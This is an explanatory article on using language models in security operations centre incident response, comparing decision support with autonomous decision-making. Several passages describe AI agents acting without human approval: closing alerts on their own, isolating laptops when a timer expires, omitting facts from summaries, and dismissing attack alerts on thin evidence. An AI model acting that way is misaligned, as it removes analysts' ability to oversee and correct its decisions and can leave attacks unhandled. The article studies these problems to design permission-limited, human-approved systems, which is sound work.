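# Human-in-the-loop generative AI in security operations centre incident response

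## What does a security operations centre decide between an alert and a closed incident?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems, investigate signs of attack and respond to attacks. Large companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or pay an outside firm to run one. SOCs have begun to use large language models (LLMs) for part of this work. An LLM is a form of generative AI that produces text, database queries and plans from text input. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the model may gather and interpret evidence, but a person must first approve actions such as disconnecting a computer from the network.

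### From alert to closed incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. Detection software compares events with rules or statistical models and raises an alert, an automatic notice, when something matches. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. An incident is one or more related alerts that the SOC treats as a single suspected or confirmed attack. Somebody has to declare it by comparing the facts with criteria the organisation wrote beforehand.

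The first step is triage, in which an analyst looks at the alert and closes it as harmless, investigates further or escalates it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a research survey, describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders that no rule has caught. Tier 1 is typically the most junior group, so the least experienced analysts make the most decisions. A decision to close an alert is also the hardest to correct later, because nobody then has a reason to look at the alert again.

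If the alert passes triage, tier 2 analysts work out which accounts and machines the activity touched and in what order. Nelson and colleagues consider assessing the overall risk at this stage, and setting the incident's priority accordingly, perhaps the most critical decision point in the process. They advise SOCs to rank incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the data at stake, how far the attacker has got and how easily the organisation could recover, rather than handle them first come, first served. They also distinguish escalation, which brings in more staff or time, from elevation, which brings in a higher level of management.

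Incident handlers then take over (in a small SOC they are often the same people as tiers 2 and 3). They confirm that the attack is real and try to contain it, for instance by isolating a computer or disabling an account. Who may order containment depends on what it would interrupt. A handler can usually isolate a laptop, but shutting down or rebuilding a critical service may need approval from the organisation's leadership. Nelson and colleagues say the incident policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. Where an outside firm runs the SOC, the contract should state whether that firm may switch off a customer's service on its own judgement. Handlers sometimes delay containment deliberately so they can gather evidence by watching the attacker. This is dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems in the meantime, and according to the guide, handlers should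 consult the legal department first.

During eradication, handlers delete malicious software, disable the accounts the attacker took over and fix the weakness that let the attacker in. During recovery, technical staff restore systems from clean backups, change passwords and rebuild what they cannot trust. They must also decide when to restore, because recovery itself disrupts work and a machine that returns to service with traces of the attacker still on it restarts the incident. Staff therefore check each machine first and ask the system's owner to confirm that it works. Throughout this work, designated people notify regulators, police, customers or business partners, with management approval and within any legal deadlines. At the end, somebody declares the recovery over, again using written criteria, and the team writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

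Response and recovery can now take weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues. When the previous edition of the guide came out in 2012, most organisations finished both within a day or two.

### The tools, and where a language model differs from them

Analysts work mainly from a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, a searchable store of logs from across the organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance for practitioners, describes how a SIEM collects logs that would otherwise be spread across many machines, applies rules to them and raises alerts. Analysts search it with a query language that varies by product.

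Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is a small program on each computer that records what runs there and can isolate the machine on command. Vendors often call this program an "agent", but it is unrelated to the AI agents discussed below.

The third tool is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries out playbooks. A playbook is a procedure for handling one type of incident, and may be a document for people to follow or a script that the SOAR platform runs by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among the automated steps. A scripted playbook for stolen passwords might end the session and open a ticket if the sign-in comes from a listed country and the employee has no travel booking. The same input always produces the same steps. The script's author makes the decision in advance,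 and a colleague can read the script line by line before it runs. However, the script may mishandle cases that its author did not foresee.

An LLM, by contrast, can produce a sensible reading of a combination of events for which nobody wrote a rule. But *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that identical inputs can give different outputs, and some of those outputs may be fabricated. Nobody can inspect the decision beforehand, because no written rule contains it. However, an LLM's output is only text, which changes nothing until a person or another program acts on it.

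An agent is an LLM that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a log search, and uses the result to choose its next step. Whoever sets it up decides which tools it can call but, unlike the author of a playbook, does not set the order of steps. An agent limited to log searches can only read data, but the same model can take a computer off the network if it has the EDR isolation command.

### How many alerts, and how many of them matter

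The best independent count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois, its supercomputing centre and IBM. They analysed 115 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person SOC faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks, and at least 27% came from failed ones. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated Java version that the organisation keeps to support an old system.

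These numbers come from one research institution with an unusually open network, and one of the researchers works with its SOC. Yang and colleagues say that the data are biased and that they do not expect the result to hold everywhere. From 2020, the daily totals overstate how many alerts people had to read, because a router handled some of them automatically. The data also leave out alerts from individual computers and commercial tools, so the SOC's full total was higher.

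Filtering alerts is hard when only one in ten thousand belongs to a real attack. If 10 of 100,000 alerts are real, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest passes on roughly 10 real alerts and 1,000 harmless ones. An analyst who opens one of these has about a 1% chance of finding an attack. Ndichu and colleagues cite earlier work by Axelsson on this "base-rate" problem and consider it a main cause of alert fatigue, in which people who receive a stream of mostly worthless alerts begin to miss real ones or respond late. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert or by skimming for alerts the tool has rated severe, and an attacker can hide among the ones they skip.

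More recent counts are smaller in scale. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, most of them from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single tool at one enterprise, or about 2,150 a day. Six rules produced all of these alerts, some of which came from an attack the researchers simulated. They also cite one SOC whose reported rate of false positives (harmless activity treated as an attack) fell from 78% to 48% after it adopted a new way of ranking alerts, though they call such reports anecdotal.

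Studies differ somewhat on how much of the problem is false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, at the University of Oxford, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. Their respondents confirmed high false positive rates but attributed most of them to benign triggers, which are correct alerts about harmless activity. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, note that an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found practitioners more troubled by management's choice of metrics than by false positives. The samples are small, but the finding about benign triggers matters for automating triage, because whether a correct alert is harmless often depends on facts outside the logs, such as what the business does, who the user is and which old systems the business has chosen to tolerate. Albanese and colleagues argue that human analysts weigh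 this kind of context and that conventional tools capture it poorly.

Analysts never reach a decision on some alerts, which the SOC in effect closes without looking at them. Ndichu and colleagues call the share of such alerts the uninvestigated rate. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper from the security training organisation SANS, reports that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace, and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. The paper's summary credits only the two-thirds figure to a survey, which SANS ran in 2025, so the other two figures are rough indications at best. Surveys by companies that sell alert-handling products are likely to overstate the backlog, because those companies offer to clear it.

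Having fewer alerts would not eliminate false negatives, which are attacks that are treated as harmless or raise no alert. Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks with their alert data, and the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of them.

### What a wrong decision costs

The British outsourcing company Capita is a well-documented case of late containment, in which detection worked but the decision after it failed. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the timings. On 22 March 2023 an employee's device downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert appeared within 10 minutes and some automated action followed, but Capita did not quarantine the device for 58 hours. Within four hours of the download, according to the law firm Alston & Bird,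 the attacker had gained a domain administrator account, which gives control over much of a company's network. The attacker later copied about a terabyte of data and deployed ransomware. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that Capita's target for responding was one hour, that its SOC was understaffed and that it had fallen well short of its targets in the preceding six months. The fine also reflects other failings, including excessive administrator rights that Capita had left in place after at least three warnings.

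Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake regular behaviour for an attack, isolate it and disrupt services. If the platform isolates a payment server, customers cannot pay until someone notices and reverses the step. Wrongly disabling one employee's account does less harm, since she loses perhaps an hour and has to call the helpdesk.

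These differences change how much evidence an action needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed intrusion costs a hundred times as much as a needless lockout. Locking the account is then justified if the chance of an attack is above about 1%. For the payment server, where a mistaken shutdown might cost half as much as a missed intrusion, the chance would have to exceed one in three. Reversibility also matters, because an administrator can reconnect a server but can't undo the theft of data.

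### An incident at 02:10

Later sections return to the following invented case. At 02:10, someone signs in to a finance employee's account from an unusual country. A new rule then appears in her mailbox that forwards messages to an outside address. Her laptop runs a script that the EDR tool has not recorded before.

Each of these has an everyday explanation. People travel, they forward mail to themselves against company policy, and IT departments push out scripts at night. Together they look a good deal worse. Uetz and colleagues make the same observation about a crashing PDF reader, a newly created user and heavy outbound traffic: none of them need justify a review alone, but on one system within a day they may mean malware and stolen data. The analyst on the night shift can consult:

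- the sign-in log, with the network address, the device, the result of any second login check and her earlier sign-ins;
- the mailbox log, with the destination of the forwarded mail and the session that created the rule;
- the EDR record, with the script itself, the program that started it, the connections it made and the laptop's own network address;
- company records, with her role, the payments she can approve, her travel bookings and the IT department's planned changes.

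Someone has to phone her to get her own explanation of what happened. Email would be a poor way to ask, because an intruder in her mailbox could read the question and answer it.

| Response | What it changes at once | Cost if the activity is harmless | Result if an attacker has her account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the alerts | Nothing | None | He keeps his access, and nobody looks again |
| Investigate | Nothing | Some of the analyst's time | He keeps his access while the analyst reads logs |
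| Revoke sessions | Every device has to sign in to her account again | A fresh login, perhaps a helpdesk call | He loses his current session, but can return if he has her password and can pass the second check |
| Isolate the laptop | The EDR tool cuts it off from the network | She cannot work on it until someone releases it | The script loses its connection, but his session abroad stays open |

The analyst can combine the last three. If the attacker controls both the account and the laptop, neither containment step is enough by itself. Neither step removes the forwarding rule, which keeps copying her mail until someone deletes it.

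## What separates decision support from autonomous decision-making?

In the 02:10 incident, a language model could pull the sign-in log, judge whether the three alerts belong together, choose between forcing a login and isolating the laptop, or send the isolation command. Vendors may call a product that does any of these an "assistant" or an "agent", so a SOC can tell little from the name about who decides. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, faced this problem long before language models existed, and security frameworks still borrow from their work.

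### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The model is intended to provide an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It is general, and the table applies it to a SOC.

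| Stage | SOC task | Little automation | Heavy automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Collect the records that bear on an alert | The analyst writes each log query | An agent chooses and runs the queries |
| Analyse information | Work out what happened and how likely an attack is | The SIEM shows matching events side by side | The model writes an account of the incident and rates its severity |
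| Select a decision | Close, investigate, escalate or contain | The tool lists the possible responses | The model picks one response |
| Carry it out | Change the status of an alert, an account or a machine | The analyst works through each console by hand | Software sends the command |

SOCs automated the top and bottom rows years ago, with SIEM and SOAR platforms. Language models are a more recent addition to the two middle rows. In a system's analytical layer, which covers acquiring and analysing information, the model gathers, interprets and presents evidence without changing anything in the monitored systems. Decision authority is the right and the practical power to decide what is done, and it belongs to the selection stage. An analyst who clicks "isolate" still has that authority even if software carries out the whole action, while one who types out a model's commands may have very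 little.

The stage a designer automates also matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with a dynamic control task, found that people benefited most when the machine took over execution, but only while it worked normally. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the selection of options reduced workload but barely improved performance. People and the machine did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone, so adding a person to this stage doesn't always help. The experiment did not involve security work. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that models built on stages of information processing describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The four stages are therefore useful for describing what a SOC tool does, but not for predicting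 how analysts will use it.

### What the published scales agree on, and what they hide

The scales distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the machine takes it, from a human on the loop, who watches the machine act and can stop or reverse what it does.

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapt the car industry's levels of driving automation to SOCs. The researchers work at Edith Cowan University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. At Level 0 analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1 the AI scores alerts and recommends steps. At Level 2 it prepares a response but waits for approval before critical actions, such as isolating an important server. At Level 3 it carries out defined tasks itself while analysts supervise, and at Level 4 it handles whole incidents and people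 audit it periodically. They also express autonomy, A, as a number between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analyst's trust in the system. All three are between 0 and 1, and the two λ terms are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how explainable the system is, how well it has performed and how certain it is. Human involvement, H, is 1 − A.

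The formula has the odd effect of letting high trust offset any amount of risk. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and isolating a certain server has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.7, the bottom of the Level 3 range. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.94, which is Level 4, although isolating the server by mistake would do as much damage as before. At full trust, autonomy is 1 for every action, however dangerous. The formula also leaves out whether the action is reversible and how much time there is to decide. The trust thresholds are imprecise too. Mohsin and colleagues require high trust for blocking a known malicious address, medium trust for sorting phishing emails with human review and low trust for investigating a previously unknown exploit, but they don't say what score counts as high.

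Setting H to 1 − A also means that human control must fall as automation rises, whereas in the four-stage model a SOC can automate all of its log collection and still leave every containment decision to people. Sheridan, whose earlier work with Verplank popularised one-dimensional levels of automation, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Mohsin and colleagues label the levels of their framework inconsistently. They title Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe analysts supervising an AI that acts by itself, which is human-on-the-loop. Elsewhere they class both Level 2 and Level 3 as on the loop, although the AI at Level 2 is supposed to wait for approval.

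In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) instead distinguishes automation, which carries out predefined tasks, from autonomy, which adapts to situations that the designers never programmed. He writes mainly about penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), and his company builds one of the tools he rates. His scale runs from Level 0, no tools, to Level 5, which he considers aspirational. Systems at Levels 4 and 5 can all plan, scan, exploit and mitigate, but only those at Level 4 still need human oversight. He considers a human to be in the loop if a person can veto the output at any point, even in a later review. His example is XBOW, a penetration testing tool that its maker advertised as needing no human input. The company's own security team reviewed the tool's findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of security flaws.

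This is a useful warning about marketing, but a system's adaptability is separate from its authority to act. By his definition, a ten-line script that isolates any computer with a certain file on it, without anyone's approval, is only automation. An agent that decides how to search the logs as it goes is much closer to autonomy, even though it may have no power to change anything.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, draws the clearest line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and thinks most disputes about human oversight are about which arrangement people mean. At his level L2, a person approves each action. At L3, a person sets in advance an "envelope" of reversible actions with limited consequences, and the machine can take those actions without further approval. He assigns levels to actions rather than products, using five criteria: how bad a mistake would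 be, whether it is reversible, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. For instance, isolating a production computer may go up to L3 if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise stays at L2. The framework is a proposal by a single academic, who states its central claims as hypotheses for others to test.

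*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), is not about security, but its method transfers easily. It rates what an agent can do on one scale, from C1 to C5, and what the organisation allows it to do on another, from A1 to A5. The agent's capability sets the highest permission level it could be given, and reviewers lower that level until the risk is acceptable. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete that work from a general goal (C4), but the company runs it under supervision (A3) because an unchecked repair job could corrupt other data. Another system, which analyses reports from oil and gas wells, could carry out tasks (C3) but is only allowed to advise (A2), partly because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well cannot be undone.

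Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, treats assisted, augmented and autonomous AI as stages that organisations move through as they mature. He has not tested the framework in live settings. Under this scheme, a SOC that keeps its model in an advisory role appears less mature, whereas Zheng and colleagues regard the gap between what a model can do and what it is permitted to do as a deliberate choice.

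| Framework | A person approves each action | The machine acts and a person supervises | What a level can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | Level 2, for critical actions | Level 3 | At Level 2 the AI may already dismiss alerts by itself |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Level 3 at most | Level 4 | Prior approval and later review both count as a human in the loop |
| Ghanem | L2 | L3 | Ranking alerts is at L4, although it affects which attacks people see |
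| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A3 | Approved actions share a level with unapproved ones that are reversible |

All four scales rank advice below action and reserve the top level for machines that work without routine human involvement, but their level numbers are not otherwise comparable. Zheng and colleagues also summarise a scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang on which the user becomes mainly an "approver" only at the fourth of five levels, and only for high-consequence situations. A buyer who hears that a product runs "at Level 3" can therefore infer almost nothing about whether it will isolate a laptop without human approval.

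### Five practical tests

Asking five questions about a single action, such as closing an alert or disabling an account, is more informative than asking them about a whole product, because the answers may differ between actions.

Decision support differs from autonomous decision-making in who selects the response. The analyst selects it when the model presents the evidence and leaves the analyst to choose among closing, investigating, revoking sessions and isolating the laptop. If the model offers only one response, the analyst can only accept or reject it, and may never think of the others. Ghanem wants approvers to form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, so that their approval reflects their own opinion.

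What happens when the person does nothing distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop better than any label. If an analyst doesn't respond to a proposal to isolate a laptop, the laptop stays connected when the human is in the loop, but when the human is on the loop, the isolation goes ahead or remains in place. A team can easily check which arrangement it has by triggering a test alert, leaving it unanswered and seeing what changes.

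Decision support differs from autonomous decision-making in whether the person sees the evidence before the action takes effect. If the system isolates a laptop at 02:11 and the analyst is notified at 02:12, the analyst can correct a mistake but not prevent it. Ghanem counts an approval as informed only if the screen shows the evidence, its source and the system's uncertainty, so a confidence score and an approval button would not be enough.

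One way to tell decision support from autonomous decision-making is to check whether the analyst has the time and power to refuse a recommendation. Ghanem compares the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs. An analyst who receives 40 approval requests an hour has 90 seconds for each, which is too little to read three logs and phone an employee. Power depends on having the access rights to stop or reverse the action, and on the organisation's procedures. If rejecting a recommendation requires a written justification and a manager's signature while accepting it takes one click, few analysts will reject anything on a night shift.

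Ghanem calls reversibility, meaning whether an action's effect can be undone, the most important of his criteria because it limits the harm an error does. Zheng and colleagues point out that reversibility depends heavily on the application. A programmer can reverse an agent's change to a code repository, but not a command that has already altered a chemical process. In a SOC, someone also has to notice the error before it can be undone. Reversibility affects how much autonomy an organisation can reasonably tolerate, but not who made the decision. A system that isolates a laptop without asking has made that decision itself, even if an analyst can release the laptop in seconds.

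Under these tests combined, a system supports a decision if nothing takes effect until a person has chosen or approved it, and that person has seen the evidence and is free to refuse. It decides autonomously if its choice takes effect when nobody responds. Some arrangements meet only the formal requirement for decision support, because a person clicks "approve" without the evidence or time to assess the action. Ghanem would not count this as oversight.

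### Closing an alert is a decision

When a model closes an alert as benign without anyone's agreement, it makes an autonomous decision that the SOC will not act on the activity. Closing an alert looks like routine administration because no computer goes offline and no employee calls the helpdesk.

In their framework, Mohsin and colleagues let the AI dismiss false positives automatically at Levels 2 and 3, although they define Level 2 as waiting for human approval and want analysts to stay involved with dismissed alerts. They also tested their own assistant, CyberAlly, which was built on an OpenAI model, in exercises on a simulated port network. They describe it as a Level 2 system that needed approval for major actions. However, it archived alerts it classified as benign and sent only suspicious or critical ones to analysts for joint review, so wrongly archiving an attack would have had the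 same result as deciding to ignore it.

A model can close alerts with very high accuracy and still discard a substantial share of real attacks. In the earlier example of a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, if a model closes 90,000 alerts, including one real one, more than 99.99% of its closures are correct, but it has discarded a tenth of the attacks. Checking a random sample afterwards is unlikely to catch errors this rare. If analysts reopen 900 of the closed alerts, or 1%, they have a 1% chance of including the real one.

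Closing an alert may not be reversible in practice. An analyst can reopen it in seconds, but the harm may be permanent before anyone does.

A conventional detection rule can also dismiss activity without human review, for example through an exception for the IT department's nightly script, but a person chose that exception. When a language model closes an alert, a person has at most chosen to let it close alerts of some general type, and the model decided to close the particular alert.

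### Ranking, summaries and countdowns

Ghanem allows machines to enrich, de-duplicate and rank alerts at L4, his level of full autonomy, arguing that this changes nothing in the monitored environment. As a control, he asks for audits of how the ranking drifts over time. The argument holds if analysts eventually read every alert, because a bad ranking then only delays their review. But if a team can read only 300 of 3,000 alerts, ranking an alert below the top 300 in effect closes it. His own criteria also point to a lower level. He reserves L4 for actions with minor consequences and inputs that an adversary cannot shape, but attackers produce some of the activity behind the alerts and have good reason to make it look unimportant.

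A summary poses the same problem within a single incident. Suppose the model reports an employee's foreign sign-in and matching travel booking but omits the new forwarding rule in her mailbox. The analyst who closes the case has selected that option with plenty of time to decide, but the model determined the outcome by omitting the one fact that did not fit. Links to the original records help only if the omitted record is among them, so the analyst also needs a list of what the model searched and access to the full results.

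Some software recommends isolating a laptop, starts a timer, and isolates the laptop when the timer runs out unless the analyst intervenes. A vendor could describe this as a recommendation that the analyst is free to reject. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, published in 1978, distinguishes a computer that acts if a person approves from one that acts unless the person stops it. The countdown belongs in the second group, because the software will isolate the laptop even if the analyst is on the phone about another incident and has no part in the decision.

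Doing nothing when the timer expires also has consequences, because the attacker keeps their access. The system is still decision support, since the model's choice does not take effect by itself, but it may be too slow to be useful. Whether a SOC should accept that delay is a separate question about speed and damage, discussed in a later section.

### Is the line only a matter of degree?

One can object that any cut-off between decision support and autonomous decision-making looks arbitrary if autonomy is a continuous quantity, as Mohsin and colleagues treat it. Even a plain list of events influences the analyst through its order. A single recommendation has more influence, and one in red letters has more still, so it is hard to name the point at which the analyst stops deciding.

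The objection is correct for influence but much weaker for effects, because permissions and defaults are configuration settings. The model's account either has the right to disable users or lacks it, and it can either close an alert or only attach a note. When a timer expires, the software either sends the command or does not. An auditor can read these settings, test them and check them again after each update. Zheng and colleagues' approach helps here because a new model may be far more capable than its predecessor while its permissions stay the same.

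Permissions must cover the SOC's own software as well as the systems it monitors. An agent with read-only access to every laptop and mailbox looks purely analytical in an access review, but it can end an investigation if it can also close tickets in the SOC's case-management software.

Permissions alone do not show whether analysts review the recommendations they approve. If a model's recommendations are wrong 5% of the time and an analyst accepts all 400 of them, about 20 wrong ones will have been approved. Ghanem suggests comparing how often people override the machine with its measured error rate, and says that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. This comparison makes human influence measurable to some extent, but someone still has to decide what override rate is good enough. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking,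 can therefore make human approval ineffective even when all the permissions are set correctly.

The pre-approved envelope, which Ghanem describes as moving the human decision upstream, is a harder case. With a scripted playbook, a person has decided nearly everything the machine does inside the envelope. A person who approves an envelope for a language model decides only that it may revoke sessions, perhaps for up to 20 accounts a night, and the model chooses which accounts. The organisation has delegated that choice, much as it might to a junior analyst. Delegation may be sensible, but it means no person decided whether to revoke a particular employee's sessions.

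### Three versions of the 02:10 incident

In the first version, the model's account can only read logs and attach notes. The model groups the three alerts and reports that the forwarding rule came from the same session as the foreign sign-in. It also reports that the employee has no travel booking and that her laptop is still on her home network. It links each statement to a record and notes that it could not determine who started the script. The alerts stay open, and if nobody looks at them within ten minutes, the system pages a second analyst. The analyst on shift reads the records, phones the employee, then revokes her sessions and isolates the laptop.

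In the second version, the model finds the same evidence but puts "revoke sessions and isolate laptop" at the top of the screen with a five-minute timer. The analyst is busy with another incident and opens this one after seven minutes, by which time the software has already done both.

In the third case, the model does find a travel booking, but the employee cancelled the trip by phone and nobody removed it from the records. The model concludes that she is abroad, that the forwarding rule is a habit and that the script is maintenance. Although it has no permission to contain anything, it closes all three alerts at 02:11.

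| Test | Evidence only | Recommendation with a timer | Automatic closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the response? | The analyst | The model, unless the analyst steps in | The model |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The alerts stay open and a second analyst gets a call | The software cuts off the account's sessions and the laptop | The alerts stay closed |
| Does the analyst see the evidence first? | Yes | Only by opening the incident within five minutes | No |
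| Can the analyst refuse in time? | Yes | Only if free to look | No, because nothing prompts a look |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, at the cost of some lost work | Yes, at the cost of some lost work | The alerts can reopen, but copied mail is gone |

The timer version led to the same containment as the evidence-only version, but faster. The decision was still autonomous, because a wrong recommendation would have gone through in the same way. On a quiet night, an analyst who read the evidence in the second minute and clicked "approve" would have made the decision. Who decides therefore depends on how busy the shift is, and can't be determined from the product's description.

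The SOC can turn the timer version into decision support by having the software page a second analyst when the timer runs out, instead of isolating the laptop. Automatic closure is harder to convert. If an analyst has to read the evidence for every proposed closure, most of the time saved disappears, but an analyst who can accept 500 closures with one click has no real chance to refuse any of them.

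## How is a system built so that the model analyses and a person decides?

A SOC can divide such a system into a reading side and an acting side that use different accounts. On the reading side, the model searches logs and writes a report, but its account cannot change the monitored systems or close an alert. On the acting side, ordinary software checks each action the model proposes against the organisation's rules, shows it to an analyst and carries it out only if the analyst approves. Published evaluations concentrate on the reading side, so the argument for designing the acting side this way relies mostly on how permissions work.

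### Collecting the evidence

First, software passes the model an alert as a record with fixed fields, including the rule that fired, the time, the account and the machine. The software should attach any other open alerts on the same account or machine, since the three alerts at 02:10 mean little separately.

It then looks up past incidents and local documents and adds them to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, which recommends triage labels and containment steps to analysts, finds past incidents. Copilot first looks for earlier incidents in the same organisation that set off the same combination of detection rules. If it finds fewer than five, it adds incidents with similar numerical profiles.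 Microsoft's security researchers checked one suggestion for each of 1,000 incidents and judged 94% relevant. Quality was lower for small organisations with little history and for very large incidents.

A relevant past incident may still have the wrong label. If an analyst closed last month's forwarding-rule alert by mistake, the lookup carries that mistake into tonight's case. The report should therefore show who closed the earlier incident and why.

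Next, the model searches the logs through a small set of tools. Each tool is a function with named arguments, such as "find events for this account between these two times", and ordinary code checks the arguments before the search runs. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, let a model choose from a list of prepared queries and add one of its own. Their code accepts the model's own query only if it reads from a single permitted table and contains no command to change data. It also limits every database search to a set period and at most five rows. A row limit keeps the model's input short but may leave out an important row, so the report should show when a search reached the limit.

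Read-only searches can do harm too. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, point out that a badly scoped query can expose private data, run up a large cloud bill or mislead the analyst. They propose a governance framework for queries that a model writes in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching security logs. The framework centres on a broker, a program that sits between the model and the logs.

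In the framework's example, an analyst investigating a suspicious scheduled task describes what she wants to find out, and the model drafts a search plan but cannot run it. Software retrieves the current table names and an approved query template, then fills in the template. The broker checks the analyst's permissions, the period, the row limit and any sensitive fields. It can approve the query, modify it, reject it or refer it to a person, and the framework requires human approval for sensitive searches. A read-only account runs the query only after these checks and any required approval. Each template has an owner, tests and a version history, so a detection engineer can correct a faulty one for everyone.

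De La Cruz and colleagues want a SOC to start with synthetic data, move to a supervised pilot on limited live data, and only then allow controlled production use. Before the pilot, at least 95% of generated queries should match the real tables, all queries should have the required time limit, and the broker should block every unsafe request that testers plant. The framework is a design by three university researchers, who say they have not shown that it works in production.

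Whether the reading side is read-only also depends on which tools it includes. *CORTEX*, a triage system discussed below, has search tools and a tool that writes an incident's status. The status tool may be able to close an incident, so it belongs on the acting side.

### A report the analyst can check

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the model may have searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University measured how often agents overlook this. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and gave five common agent designs 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. All five agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and had to find their own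 evidence.

Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One agent, which used each search result to choose its next search, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, but 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something. Four of the five agents retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody reviews dismissals.

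Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which a program without a language model runs the searches. One model requests searches, and the program checks each request, runs it and adds the outcome (records found, nothing found or search failed) to a ledger whose entries are never altered. The model must cite ledger entries for its verdict, and an empty search counts as an open question unless it establishes a harmless explanation. To dismiss an alert, AIDA needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a search complete enough to justify closing the alert.

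A report for an analyst can use the same structure. Each claim links to its raw record, and a separate list shows which searches failed, returned nothing or reached a row limit, and which available sources the model never opened. Software can compile this list from the ledger, which is safer than having the model write it, because a model that overlooked the mailbox log may also leave it off the list.

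A reviewer who sees only the results of a search may not notice how narrow the search was. In a second attack scenario, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts after searching for a web address that appeared only once in the logs. The search returned only the original alert, and two other models reviewed AIDA's verdict and agreed with it. An analyst who saw the search could have run a wider one, though Tsegai and colleagues did not test how analysts use the ledger.

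Software can also check the form of the model's output. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that reviews incidents for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. It gathers evidence for and against each explanation. If the model's output repeatedly breaks the required format or lacks support in the records, the software discards it. Discarding output is a safe default for an agent that only adds alerts, but in triage it is safer to leave the existing alert open.

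Over 120 days, 208 customer organisations graded 1,088 of this agent's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. Microsoft conducted the study itself, and the grades come from a small group that chose to respond, out of the tens of thousands of organisations where the agent runs.

### One agent, several agents or a prepared workflow

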